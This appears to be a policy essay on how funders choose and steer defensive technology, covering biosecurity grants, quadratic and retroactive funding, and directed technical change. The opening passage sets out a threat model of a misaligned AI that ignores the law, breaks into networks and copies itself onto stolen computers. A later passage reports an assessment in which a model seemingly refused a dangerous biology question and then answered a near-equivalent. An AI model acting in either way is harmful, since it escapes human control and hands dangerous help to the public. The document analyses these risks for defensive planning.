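An AI system acting against people on its own initiative would fit neither pattern well. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* agrees with Tabarrok that the balance is central to whether humanity could defend itself against a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with people's. But there are no past wars of this kind to learn from. A comment on Tabarrok's essay suggests invasive species and new pathogens as better models than armies, though a species doesn't plan and its victims can't prepare.

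*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* describes two disadvantages for defenders. Their AI systems would have to obey the law, while a hostile one could ignore it. A hostile system might also need to win in only one field: computer networks, biology or physical infrastructure. If defenders had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding each field, they would have about a 73 per cent chance of holding all three. The real chances are unknown and probably not independent, since an AI that broke into computer networks could use them to attack power stations. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio would be hard even to define, because an AI that can copy itself onto stolen computers could enlarge its forces at almost no cost.

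## How do funders decide which technologies to back?

Funders lack a reliable measure of the offence–defence balance, and few publish a scoring formula. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, supports defensive acceleration but complains that nobody seems to have spelled out what it means in practice. Still, most of the criteria in funders' calls for applications and announcements fall under six questions: how large the harm is, whether the tool helps protectors more than attackers, whether markets neglect it, how soon people could use it, what else it depends on, and whether extra money would make it arrive sooner.

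### The tests in practice

Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, puts the size of the harm first in its 2026 *Request for Proposals* for biosecurity projects. It concentrates on catastrophes, such as an outbreak of an engineered virus or of mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules. It says work on clean air and protective equipment should aim to cut the amount of pathogen people inhale by orders of magnitude. A filter that halves exposure may be cost-effective against flu, but it would fall far short of that target.

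Buterin's main test, in *d/acc*, is whether a tool works better for building and protecting than for destroying. Clifford (2024), in *Introducing def/acc at EF*, describes a choice between weakening attack and strengthening defence, and calls better defensive technology "close to a free lunch". One of his examples is missile defence, which he thinks would avert the disaster in a recent book about nuclear war. The dispute over Reagan's missile shield suggests that this example, at least, has drawbacks.

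Funders who give money away care more than other funders about whether markets neglect a problem. Zaremba explains in *Resilience in the age of AI* that large companies can already spend heavily on their own cybersecurity, so the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, expects to focus on organisations with fewer resources. Investors have to apply almost the opposite test, because a company will fail if nobody will ever pay for its product, even if the product would protect many people.

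Funders who think danger is close prefer tools that people can use soon. Coefficient Giving wants protective tools that can work on short notice, and it especially encourages applicants who will judge themselves by concrete real-world results. Zaremba also looks for large, near-term risks where the foundation can have an immediate impact. This preference counts against research that might take ten years but then work much better.

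Some projects are valuable mainly because others depend on them. Buterin's "deep funding" scheme tries to reward these projects by using a dependency graph, a map of how much each project contributed to the success of others. Suppose jurors give a genetic database 40 per cent of the credit for a new vaccine, and give a small data-cleaning program half the credit for the database. The program earns 20 per cent of the credit for the vaccine, even if hardly anyone has heard of it. Jurors compare two projects' value to a particular outcome, which Buterin thinks is much easier than judging a project's value to humanity. People can be insensitive to scale when they make large judgements of that kind. In a well-known study, they offered about 80 dollars to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Each juror answers only a small random sample of questions, and competing AI models fill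 in the rest. The scheme weights the models by how well they fit the jurors' answers.

The graph divides credit among existing work, so it is less useful for finding missing components. Coefficient Giving asks about these directly. For example, it would fund research on whether particular biological datasets are bottlenecks for dangerous abilities in AI models, or whether developers could make up for lacking them with more computing power. If a dataset is a bottleneck, restricting it might delay those abilities.

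Finally, a funder has to ask what would happen without the grant. SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs, is an unusually clear example. Its laboratory could process more than 80 samples a week but was running well below that because supplies were expensive, so more money would increase testing almost at once. In many other fields, more money doesn't help until someone makes a discovery. If another funder would have paid for the same project six months later, the grant has brought it forward by only six months.

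### Five funders and how they choose

Buterin's fund, Balvi, grew out of huge amounts of SHIB, a joke cryptocurrency, that people had sent him. According to The Defiant's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics*, he destroyed 90 per cent of it, worth over $6 billion at the time, and gave the rest to CryptoRelief, which Sandeep Nailwal had founded in 2021 to pay for Covid relief in India. CryptoRelief allocated $100 million to Covid research that Buterin wanted to fund. He and Nailwal later agreed on another $100 million, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin pledges millions for COVID-19, future pandemic research*. The projects include ventilation, air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light and treatments for long Covid. Grantees must open-source as much of their research as is viable, a condition that follows from Buterin's views on decentralisation. By January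 2025 several Balvi grantees had built successful businesses on open-source products.

Entrepreneurs First, a London investor, chooses people before technologies. For its 2024 programme on defensive acceleration, it paid selected individuals' living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for co-founders and ideas. It could then invest $125,000 for 8 per cent of a new company, plus another $125,000 that would turn into shares later. Clifford, a co-founder of the firm, ran the programme himself and also accepted a very few existing teams. Microsoft, the programme's exclusive cloud partner, offered start-ups up to $350,000 in computing credits, more than the firm's own investment. On his website, Clifford describes the programme in the past tense.

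This method suits a field where nobody knows which products will work, because a good team can change its idea. But it means funders don't test whether a product is defensive until late. A team might enter with a plan for pandemic detection and leave with a general AI tool that sells better.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body whose first chair was Clifford, lets its programme directors choose what to fund. Each director, usually a scientist or engineer, designs a programme around a neglected technical question and then selects the teams. One programme, Safeguarded AI, began with £59 million to develop mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. In 2025 the agency also committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including some small outdoor experiments. People disagree about whether geoengineering is defensive at all, and a committee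 that needed everyone's agreement would probably have avoided it, so this funding shows how much depends on a director's judgement.

Coefficient Giving relies on specialist staff who investigate each grant. Applicants to its 2026 call, which closed on 11 May, sent at most 500 words, and those who passed the first stage could expect an investigation lasting one or two months. Coefficient Giving has not decided when to open another call. It expected to give more than $100 million for biosecurity this year. Individual grants can be much smaller. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of the money, lists grants of $450,000 for Brown University's Pandemic Center and $264,000 for MIT's Media Lab, both from March 2025, in *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"*.

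Coefficient Giving is also the most open about what it turns down. It says it is "much less likely" to fund rapid diagnostics, ultraviolet light for occupied rooms, broad-spectrum drugs, protection for agriculture, better intelligence on attackers, or early warning through metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample without looking for a particular germ. It does not explain why, but it has supported both ultraviolet light and metagenomic sequencing in the past, so it presumably sees some value in them.

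The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, has chosen to fund early warning. It gave SecureBio $17.2 million to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three, and to expand swab testing to three more cities. If infections double every four days, acting eleven days sooner means facing about one-seventh as many cases.

The OpenAI Foundation has grown fast. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that it held OpenAI shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. That year it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. Beaty's Associated Press article *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that in March 2026 it pledged to give $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved that much in eight months and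 paid out hundreds of millions, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Most of its announced programmes are about jobs, communities and curing diseases. Its resilience programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants when the programme's leader, OpenAI co-founder Zaremba, set out its strategy.

The priorities of the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme have already changed. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor named young people, biosecurity and the safety of AI models as its initial areas. Zaremba's later list adds cybersecurity.

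| Funder | Who chooses | Money | What decides most | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balvi | Buterin and collaborators | $200 million allocated in two rounds | Open, decentralised protection against disease | Several grantees running open-source businesses in January 2025 |
| Entrepreneurs First | Clifford | $250,000 per company | Talent of the founders | Programme ran in 2024 |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency | Programme directors | £59 million for Safeguarded AI | A neglected technical question | Climate-cooling research added in 2025 |
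| Coefficient Giving | Specialist staff | Over $100 million for biosecurity in 2026 | Size of the catastrophe, and use at scale | Call closed in May 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Zaremba's team, for resilience | Over $130 million in resilience grants | Near-term risk and immediate impact | $1 billion approved across all programmes by December 2026 |

### Looking for gaps

All five methods depend on who applies or whom the funder knows. A funder can also start from a danger and look for protection that nobody is building. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a scheme for this. It assumes that a dangerous AI capability already exists and has spread to some extent. People could still interrupt the path to harm by avoiding the harmful use, defending against it so that it does no damage, or remedying the damage afterwards. The paper applies the scheme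 to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers.

A gang might use AI to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. Arresting such gangs helps people avoid the attack, because fewer criminals will try it. Well-maintained software defends the hospital if somebody does try. Offline copies of patient records are a remedy, since doctors can go on treating people while engineers restore the system. A funder who listed every existing project under avoidance, defence and remedy might find a dozen companies selling defence and nobody helping small hospitals practise working without computers.

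*Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026), published by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, divides protection against biological threats into four layers: delay, detect, withstand and combat. Two more layers, policy and field-building (attracting and training people), support them. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA would delay an attacker, sequencing wastewater would detect an outbreak, masks and clean air would let people withstand it, and vaccines and drugs would combat the disease. Scharfman and Strahle want these layers built early because AI assistance may improve at the pace of computing, while physical protection cannot.

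In its call, Coefficient Giving favours delaying and withstanding, along with policy and field-building, but lists most detection and medical treatment as less likely to be funded. The OpenAI Foundation plans to fund prevention, detection and response, so together the two funders leave fewer gaps than either would alone.

An empty place on such a map is only a reason to look more closely, because governments and drug companies may already spend billions there, or there may be nothing useful to buy. Scharfman and Strahle point out that the unit supporting the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, has four staff and an annual budget of $2.2 million. The unit is clearly neglected, but doubling its budget would not give the treaty the means of enforcement it lacks.

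Founders also need to know what to build. *The Launch Sequence*, published in 2025 by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, collects concrete proposals for using AI to advance science and security. One proposal, the Great Refactor, would have AI tools translate widely used old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. Another would expand metagenomic detection, which Coefficient Giving ranks low and the OpenAI Foundation funds. Proposals this specific are easier to criticise than a layer on a map, because a reviewer can ask who would do the work, what it would cost and when it would be finished.

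### Scoring two projects

The table helps explain the disagreement over metagenomic detection by scoring a three-day warning system against a stockpile of reusable respirators for hospital, power and water workers. The scores, out of five, are illustrative, and no funder has published them.

| Test | Warning system | Respirators | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm prevented | 5 | 3 | A warning could help everyone, but the stockpile covers key workers |
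| Favours protection | 4 | 5 | An attacker could study the warning system for weaknesses |
| Neglected by markets | 5 | 3 | Hospitals and factories already buy respirators |
| Soon usable | 4 | 5 | Respirators already exist |
| Works without other measures | 1 | 4 | A warning is useless if nobody acts on it |
| Extra money brings it forward | 5 | 3 | Governments might buy respirators later anyway |
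| **Total** | **24** | **23** | |

The warning system has a slightly higher total score, but the total doesn't show its worst weakness, which is that everyone might ignore the warning. High scores on other criteria cannot make up for that. SecureBio itself says that detection is only worthwhile if it is fast enough to trigger an effective response.

Suppose instead that the two projects cost the same. The warning system would prevent 30 per cent of deaths in a severe pandemic if governments acted within days, and none if they didn't. The respirators would prevent 12 per cent either way, by keeping essential services running. The warning system would prevent more deaths on average only if the chance of prompt action were above 12/30, or 40 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance, it would prevent an average of 6 per cent of deaths, half as many as the respirators, and with a 60 per cent chance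 it would prevent 18 per cent.

So the ranking depends mainly on how governments behave, which neither project controls. Covid is a discouraging precedent. Scientists in China published the virus's genome in January 2020, but most Western governments waited until March to impose major restrictions. A funder could therefore choose the respirators, or fund both the warning system and work on agreements about what officials will do when it raises an alarm. The projects also complement each other, since workers need to know when to put the respirators on.

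### Can funders predict what will work?

Some evidence suggests that experienced funders can forecast short-term results. *How accurate are our predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) scored more than 700 forecasts that Open Philanthropy's staff had made about their grants. The staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events they called 70 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time. But their average Brier score, which measures the squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, was about 0.22. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25. The staff knew roughly how uncertain they were, but often could not tell which grants would succeed.

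Those forecasts also concerned things that people could check within a few years, such as whether a grantee would reach a milestone. It is much harder to check whether a grant lowered the risk of a catastrophe. If no engineered pandemic happens in the next decade, that may be because defences were good or because nobody attempted an attack. Investors get a clearer signal from sales and share prices, but a cybersecurity company can do well on both by protecting banks that would have been safe anyway.

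Specific targets are therefore useful even though they measure only part of what matters. SecureBio aims to reach three-day detection within a year of the grant. The OpenAI Foundation will then be able to see whether it was right about the speed, but it will take longer to learn whether faster detection saves lives.

### When AI companies pay for the remedy

OpenAI builds models that might help attackers, and it also invests in biological defence. *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (The Star, 2025) reported that OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio in November 2025, a month after backing Valthos, another biosecurity start-up. Hannu Rajaniemi, a co-founder of Red Queen Bio, wants defences to grow at least as fast as the threat from people misusing AI. If that threat grows, demand for Red Queen Bio's products and the value of OpenAI's stake might also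 grow.

The stake is far too small to give OpenAI much reason to make its models more dangerous. A more realistic worry is that an AI company will prefer remedies that let it keep releasing stronger models and neglect those that might slow it down. Coefficient Giving, for instance, wants AI tests convincing enough to force action if a model fails them, and an organisation that regularly tries to break AI companies' safeguards. An AI company has less reason to fund these. But AI companies know what their models can do before anyone else does, and they have a lot to lose from a disaster.

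The OpenAI Foundation is legally separate from the company, but its wealth depends on the company's success. It also funds SecureBio, whose AI team assesses the dangers of OpenAI's models. According to SecureBio, the grant can be used only for its detection work and puts no limits on what any part of the organisation can publish. The AI team has its own leadership and budget.

These terms prevent open pressure, but the hope of another grant could still make evaluators a little more lenient. In one encouraging early case, SecureBio's AI team published an assessment in April 2026, while the foundation was considering the grant, that reported a weakness in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous biological question and then gave a closely related answer that was nearly as useful. OpenAI had paid for the assessment, as AI companies commonly do, and that payment is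 a more direct conflict of interest than the grant to the detection team.

Pooling money can make an evaluator less dependent on one company. The AI Safety Fund has more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, managed the fund at first, but announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. A researcher who offends one of the four companies might still get money from the fund, but one whose findings would cost all four money is less protected, unless the philanthropic donors have real influence over funding decisions.

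## Which incentives change the direction of invention?

Companies pay for most of the world's research and development, and they choose projects largely by expected profit. They spend far more than even the OpenAI Foundation's billion dollars a year. A funder can pay for protective research indefinitely, or try to make it profitable enough for companies to take over. Economists have studied the second approach most closely in energy, where clean technologies compete with dirty ones.

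### How research follows profit

Directed technical change is the theory of how prices, market size and past research determine which technologies people invent. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, model an economy with a clean sector and a dirty one. In each period scientists choose a sector to work in. A successful scientist improves an existing machine and holds a patent on it for that period. Scientists compare the expected profit Π from clean research (c) and dirty research (d):

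Πc / Πd = (ηc / ηd) × (pc / pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc / Ld) × (Ac / Ad)

Here η is the chance that research succeeds, p is the price of what the sector produces, L is the number of people working in it, and A is the average quality of its machines before the new research. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how heavily production relies on machines. If the ratio is above 1, clean research pays better.

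The quality of existing machines draws inventors towards the more advanced sector, because improving a good machine by a tenth is worth more than improving a poor one by a tenth. Prices draw them towards the less advanced sector, whose output is scarcer and more expensive. The effect of market size depends on how easily buyers can switch between the two sectors' products. When clean and dirty energy do the same job, buyers mostly use the cheaper one, so the advanced sector also has the larger market for new machines.

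Acemoglu and colleagues measure ease of switching with the elasticity of substitution, ε. Above 1, the two products are substitutes. Below 1, they are complements, which people tend to use together. If research is equally likely to succeed in both sectors, the profit ratio comes to roughly:

(Ac / Ad)^((1−α)(ε−1))

Suppose clean machines are half as good as dirty ones and α is one-third. With close substitutes (ε = 3), clean research earns about 40 per cent as much as dirty research. With complements (ε = 0.5), it earns about 26 per cent more than dirty research.

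With substitutes, the gap widens because scientists improve the dirty machines, which makes dirty research even more attractive in the next period. A subsidy can reverse this. In the example, it has to add about 150 per cent to the profits of clean research at first, but only 35 per cent once clean machines are 80 per cent as good as dirty ones. The government can stop paying once clean machines have caught up, because clean research is then more profitable.

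Delaying the switch to clean research makes it more expensive, because clean machines then need longer to catch up. If research improves machines by 5 per cent a year, clean machines that start half as good as dirty ones need about 14 years to catch up. If the government waits ten years while scientists keep improving the dirty machines, catching up then takes about 24 years.

The result holds only if the products are close enough substitutes, which requires ε to be at least 1.5 when α is one-third. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, a temporary subsidy moves all research to the clean sector, but dirty production keeps growing and the government has to intervene permanently. If the products are complements, environmental disaster can be avoided in the model only by stopping long-run growth. Even with close substitutes, the best policy combines research subsidies with a carbon tax, because the tax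 also cuts pollution from machines already in use.

Steering may not need worldwide agreement. In a two-region extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues find that regulation in the North alone may be enough to avoid a global disaster if the substitutes are close enough, although coordinated policy would be better.

### Does the model fit defence?

Acemoglu and colleagues write about energy, so applying their model to defence is an inference. The model fits substitute technologies best. For example, a government might subsidise companies that make DNA as a monitored service until the service is so quick and cheap that few laboratories want their own synthesis machine. Research on better machines would then earn less, and the government could end the subsidy. But this would not remove the most dangerous customers, because anyone planning to build a virus would still want a private machine.

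Safety and defensive technologies are more often complements of the risky technology than substitutes for it. Airbags are useful only in cars, and firms buy more security software when attacks increase. If the model carries over, research should shift towards whichever side has fallen behind. Better tools for attackers would make defence more profitable without any subsidy, which may partly explain why spending on cybersecurity has kept pace with the online economy. A temporary subsidy would not change the long-run direction of research, because scientists would gradually return to their old division of effort after it ended.

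Such a subsidy could still be worth paying, because a defence may need a lead of only a few years over a particular hazard. But its funders should not expect protective equipment to take over the market and pay for itself, as solar panels have begun to do.

Market incentives to develop protection are weakest for the most serious dangers. Companies pay for fraud protection because they lose money to fraud every week, but hardly anyone will pay for protection against an engineered pandemic until one has happened. Funding a safety technology may also speed up the technology it is meant to make safer, because the two are complements. Better brakes make fast cars easier to sell, and safeguards that lead hospitals to trust an AI model enlarge the market for more capable models.

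### What prices and promises to buy have achieved

There is good evidence that inventors respond to prices. In a study cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins found that innovation mainly made air conditioners cheaper to buy while energy prices were stable, but made them more efficient after oil prices jumped. Popp found a similar response in American patents from 1970 to 1994.

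Aghion, Dechezlepretre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, tested the theory on the car industry. They followed individual firms' patents across 80 countries over several decades, separating petrol and diesel engines from clean technologies such as electric and hybrid cars. They report that firms facing higher fuel prices, including tax, patented more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones. Firms also tended to continue with the kind of technology they had worked on before, and the kind of research going on around them influenced them too. The model predicts this self-reinforcing pattern for substitutes.

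Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, since many are worthless and some good inventions are never patented. The study also concerns fuel costs, which drivers pay directly, while the risk of a pandemic has no such price. A law making companies liable for catastrophic harm might create one, but insurers and courts would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

Pull funding is another way to create a market. The funder promises money for a result, through a prize or a commitment to buy, and pays nothing if nobody delivers. One large test began in 2007, when five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers that agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose received extra money for early doses.

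Michael Kremer, who had long championed such commitments, reviewed the results in 2020 with Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder. They counted three vaccines and more than 150 million immunised children, and cited an estimate of 700,000 lives saved. Not all of this is due to the commitment, because a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, and Pfizer and GSK, which received most of the money, were already well advanced with newer versions. Médecins Sans Frontières complained that donors were overpaying two rich companies.

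Kremer and co-authors compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the rest of the world about five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. The two vaccines differ in other ways, so this is suggestive at best. The commitment probably did more to build factories and speed delivery than to cause invention, though faster delivery is itself valuable for defence. The commitment is more likely to have encouraged the invention of the third pneumococcal vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India at about $2 a dose, than of the first two, but its developers also had grants.

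A purchase commitment also requires the buyer to describe the product in advance. A buyer can do this for a respirator by specifying that it must filter a given share of particles and last for years, but it is much harder for a drug against a virus that doesn't exist yet.

### Steering towards workers

The same economics can serve goals other than defence. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask which inventions would raise the demand for labour and create better-paid jobs. They consider whether an invention complements workers or replaces them, how much of the income from the goods involved goes to labour, and how well paid the affected workers are. An earlier draft (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) gives the example of an intelligent assistant that makes a worker more productive. The 2026 version also considers taxing robots.

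In their framework, steering helps most where social safety nets work badly. If governments could cheaply compensate everyone who lost out, they could let companies invent whatever was most productive and share the proceeds. As technology lowers the value of labour, steering at first becomes more useful. Past a certain point, it becomes less useful because propping up wages achieves little, and governments should rely more on redistribution. Steering should then focus more on human well-being and less on productivity.

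The case for steering technology is stronger for defence against catastrophic risks than for jobs, because no later payment can compensate people who have died.

### Quadratic funding

Subsidies and purchase commitments need someone who already knows what to pay for. Quadratic funding is meant for sponsors who don't. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, propose that people donate to projects they value and that a sponsor tops up the donations. Each project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of the donations:

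total = (√c1 + √c2 + … + √cn)²

The table shows four ways of donating $100. The last column applies a version for sponsors with limited money, described below.

| Donations | Project receives | Sponsor pays | Project receives if the sponsor covers a tenth of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person gives $100 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 people give $25 each | $400 | $300 | $130 |
| 25 people give $4 each | $2,500 | $2,400 | $340 |
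| 100 people give $1 each | $10,000 | $9,900 | $1,090 |

Quadratic funding is designed to remove the temptation to let others pay. Suppose each of 100 people gains 2 cents from every dollar a project receives. Together they gain $2, so the project deserves more money, but nobody will give a dollar to get 2 cents back. Under quadratic funding, if all 100 give equal amounts, a small increase by one of them raises the project's total by about 100 times as much, so an extra dollar returns about $2 to the person who gives it. People keep giving until another dollar for the project is worth only 1 cent to each of them, or $1 to the whole group, which is where funding should stop.

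The proof assumes that donors act independently, know what a project is worth to them and use one account each. It also assumes that the sponsor can pay whatever the formula requires. Real sponsors can't, so Buterin and colleagues suggest paying only a fraction α of the match (a different α from the one in the model of research). When α is a tenth, an extra dollar from one of the 100 donors brings in about $11 instead of $100. Large projects remain underfunded, but less than they would be with donations alone.

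Gitcoin, a platform for funding open-source projects, has used quadratic funding for years, mostly for software connected with Ethereum. In its twenty-third round, it distributed more than $600,000 in matching money among 235 projects, based on about $95,000 in donations from nearly 10,000 donors. The average match was roughly $2,500, enough to pay a programmer for a week or two. Funders have also used quadratic funding directly for defence. According to EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026), a round for Ethereum's security accepted 134 of more than 250 applications and closed in May with a last-minute contribution of $200,000 from a trading firm.

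### Fraud, popularity and missing votes

The formula gives a project as much for fake donors as for real ones. Someone who sends $100 to their own project through 100 fake accounts receives $10,000. The incentive to cheat grows as the sponsor's money increases relative to the donations. In October 2025, for example, 328 people who gave a total of $6,918 determined how to divide a pool of $100,000, though no project could take more than 15 per cent.

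In *Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective*, Buterin reports an unprecedented amount of attempted fraud, including bribery, impersonation and many donations that clearly came from a single address. Checking phone numbers seemed to help. He also favours an encrypted system in which donors cannot prove whom they supported, so anyone offering a bribe cannot tell whether it worked. He writes that quadratic funding would not be a very good mechanism, whatever its theoretical virtues, if organisers had to judge every suspicious case by hand.

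Honest donors can also be poor judges. The sixth round set aside money for projects helping black communities, and Black Girls CODE, which had taken part in earlier rounds, received over 80 per cent of it. Buterin guesses that Ethereum users already knew the group and understood teaching people to code better than they understood bail funds. In his review of the previous round, which included Covid projects, he expects the mechanism to perform worse when donors lack expertise (*Reviewing the Gitcoin Grants Round 5*, reprinted by HackerNoon, 2020). This is a serious problem for biosecurity, where few people can tell a useful air-disinfection project from a useless one. Software that works in the background also tends to attract less money, because donors have never heard of it.

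Donors' attention also shifts between rounds. White Hat Hacking, a project that looks for security flaws so that people can fix them, received $15,704 in matching money in the fifth round and $5,728 in the sixth. The sixth-round figure would have been $3,676 without a temporary rule that carried over a third of each donor's previous contributions. Protective work has to be kept up, and a security researcher can't easily plan around an income that falls by nearly two-thirds in one round.

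Quadratic funding's most important gap for steering technology is that ordinary donations can only add money. A gene-editing kit with a hundred supporters receives the same match as a harmless project with a hundred supporters, even if a million other people consider the kit dangerous. Buterin therefore proposed negative contributions, which he defends in *Negative votes in quadratic funding* as a natural extension of the mathematics. If 100 people give $1 each to a project and 20 pay $1 each to oppose it, subtracting the opponents' square roots from the supporters' before squaring the sum cuts the total from $10,000 to $6,400.

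Gitcoin tried negative votes in its fifth round. Very few people used them, and the effect on the results was negligible. Some users objected so strongly to penalising others that they donated to every project that had received a negative vote. Gitcoin concedes in its archive that the experiment "didn't fare well". Buterin still thought that some filter for bad projects would be necessary, perhaps with the negative votes hidden. Quadratic funding can speed up good projects but still has no working way to discourage dangerous ones, though one unpopular trial on a small platform doesn't show that negative votes can never work.

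### Paying for results after the fact

Retroactive funding rewards projects that have already proved useful, on the theory that people can judge past benefits more easily than future ones. Unlike a purchase commitment, it usually sets no price or specification in advance. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, has run several funding rounds in which selected voters awarded its tokens to projects.

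The voting rule can matter as much as the voters' opinions. *Opening the RetroPGF ballot box*, an analysis of 21,813 votes, describes how the project Modular Crypto received 50 votes, 18 of them for more than 25,000 tokens. Another 31 voters gave it small amounts and one gave it nothing, which lowered its median. Small votes that helped borderline projects qualify could hurt projects with stronger support. Joan, who was in the non-expert group in a later round, recalls in *Joan's RPGF5 Reflections* that Optimism separated experts from other voters as an experiment and told the experts not to talk to the rest.

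A team also needs money before it has results. *GG24 Public Goods Tooling Development Round* describes a recent Gitcoin round that combined advance funding with payment for results. Judges estimated each project's share of the total value created, and the organisers subtracted any advance the project had received. A project with a $15,000 share and a $10,000 advance would be owed up to $5,000 more, while one that underdelivered would get nothing further.

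Retroactive funding has the same gap as quadratic funding. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* points out that it can reward success but cannot penalise harm. A tool with a 60 per cent chance of doing $1 million worth of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing $3 million worth of harm would, on average, do $600,000 of net harm. But a team that expects a reward if the tool does good, and loses nothing if it does harm, has an incentive to release it. The research agenda also includes the question of how to prevent bias when evaluators have a stake in the outcome.

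Retroactive funding rewards visible results, which many defences, such as screening DNA orders, may never produce. It is much better suited to a tool that has fixed thousands of known software flaws.

### Has deep funding worked?

Buterin designed deep funding partly to help the background projects that popularity contests overlook. As in his original proposal, human jurors compare a few pairs of projects and AI models predict the rest. *Deepfunding Jury Analysis* (2025) counted 611 votes from 51 jurors by August 2025. In a trial later that year, 30 entrants submitted models to predict the jurors' comparisons of 45 software projects, and the winning model's predictions determined each project's share of the money.

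The trial also tested a prediction market, in which model builders bet more than $10,000 on their forecasts of the jurors' judgements. Of ten who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three a minor loss, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. The organisers then used market prices to divide a larger sum, $350,000, among 98 projects and the software they depend on. If market prices imply that a project deserves a tenth of the money and 80 per cent of that share is for its own work, the project receives $28,000 and its dependencies share $7,000. A project that buys shares in itself to raise its price should lose money when the jurors give their verdicts, whereas a project that cheats in quadratic funding mostly risks its reputation.

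This protection depends on the quality of the verdicts. *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports that in the first phase, jurors disagreed 40 per cent of the time about which of two projects was more valuable. They also exaggerated the differences between projects. The median juror called one project five times as valuable as the other, but the values that best fitted all the answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as a tool for writing it. Combined with the other answers, that rating gave Solidity about a quarter of all the funding, and nobody could tell whether the juror had intended this.

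Allan Niemerg, who ran the later data collection, built a new voting app that shows jurors an AI-written summary of each project and a suggested answer. Jurors liked the summaries. The suggestions could undermine Buterin's idea that human judgement should steer the AI, because a juror who doesn't know a project may simply accept them. The suggestions mostly follow one earlier set of estimated values, since Niemerg told the model to depart from those values less than 10 per cent of the time.

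Finding jurors proved harder than designing the app. Buterin publicised its launch in December 2025, but after about three months only some 20 people had completed the whole process. The best information came from sitting down with software maintainers one at a time, which Niemerg says cannot scale. He recommends requiring projects to supply a juror before they can receive money. The organisers planned to settle the market and make the payments after Gitcoin's next round. The payments will show whether traders predicted the jurors' decisions well, but learning whether the money improved the software will take longer.

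### Who fills the pool?

All these rules divide money that somebody else has to provide, and that money is hard to raise. In February 2026 the Ethereum Foundation's *Funding Coordination* page described how teams behind widely used open-source projects regularly run out of grants. One of them maintains libp2p, a networking library that several Ethereum programs depend on. In June, Trent Van Epps, who used to work at the foundation, warned of a $20 million funding shortfall for Ethereum, according to *ETH Needs $30M For Core Developers* (Mathew, 2026). Gitcoin laid off staff and closed parts of its business, though its *gtc retrospective* notes that other platforms have taken up its ideas.

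Ethereum is an unusually good place to try such schemes. Its users hold valuable tokens whose price depends on the software working, many of them understand the code, and they enjoy experimenting with new ways to share money. Far more people would benefit from better protection against pandemics, but their only common funds are government budgets raised through taxes.

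## Have defensive programmes in software and biology helped defenders?

A defensive programme can raise money, build a tool and persuade people to use it without reducing harm, so each of these steps needs its own evidence. Software programmes have led to thousands of repairs, but there is little evidence yet that attacks do less damage as a result. In biology, the newest programmes have mostly promised money and access to AI models. Researchers have tested older protections, such as air filters, in buildings where people live and work, and the benefits so far look modest.

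### The AI Cyber Challenge

The most carefully controlled evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025 to encourage AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. For the final, described in *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the organisers planted 63 flaws in widely used open-source programs. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that AI models could not recall the answers from their training data. Seven of the original 42 teams reached the final, where their systems ran without human help for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models.

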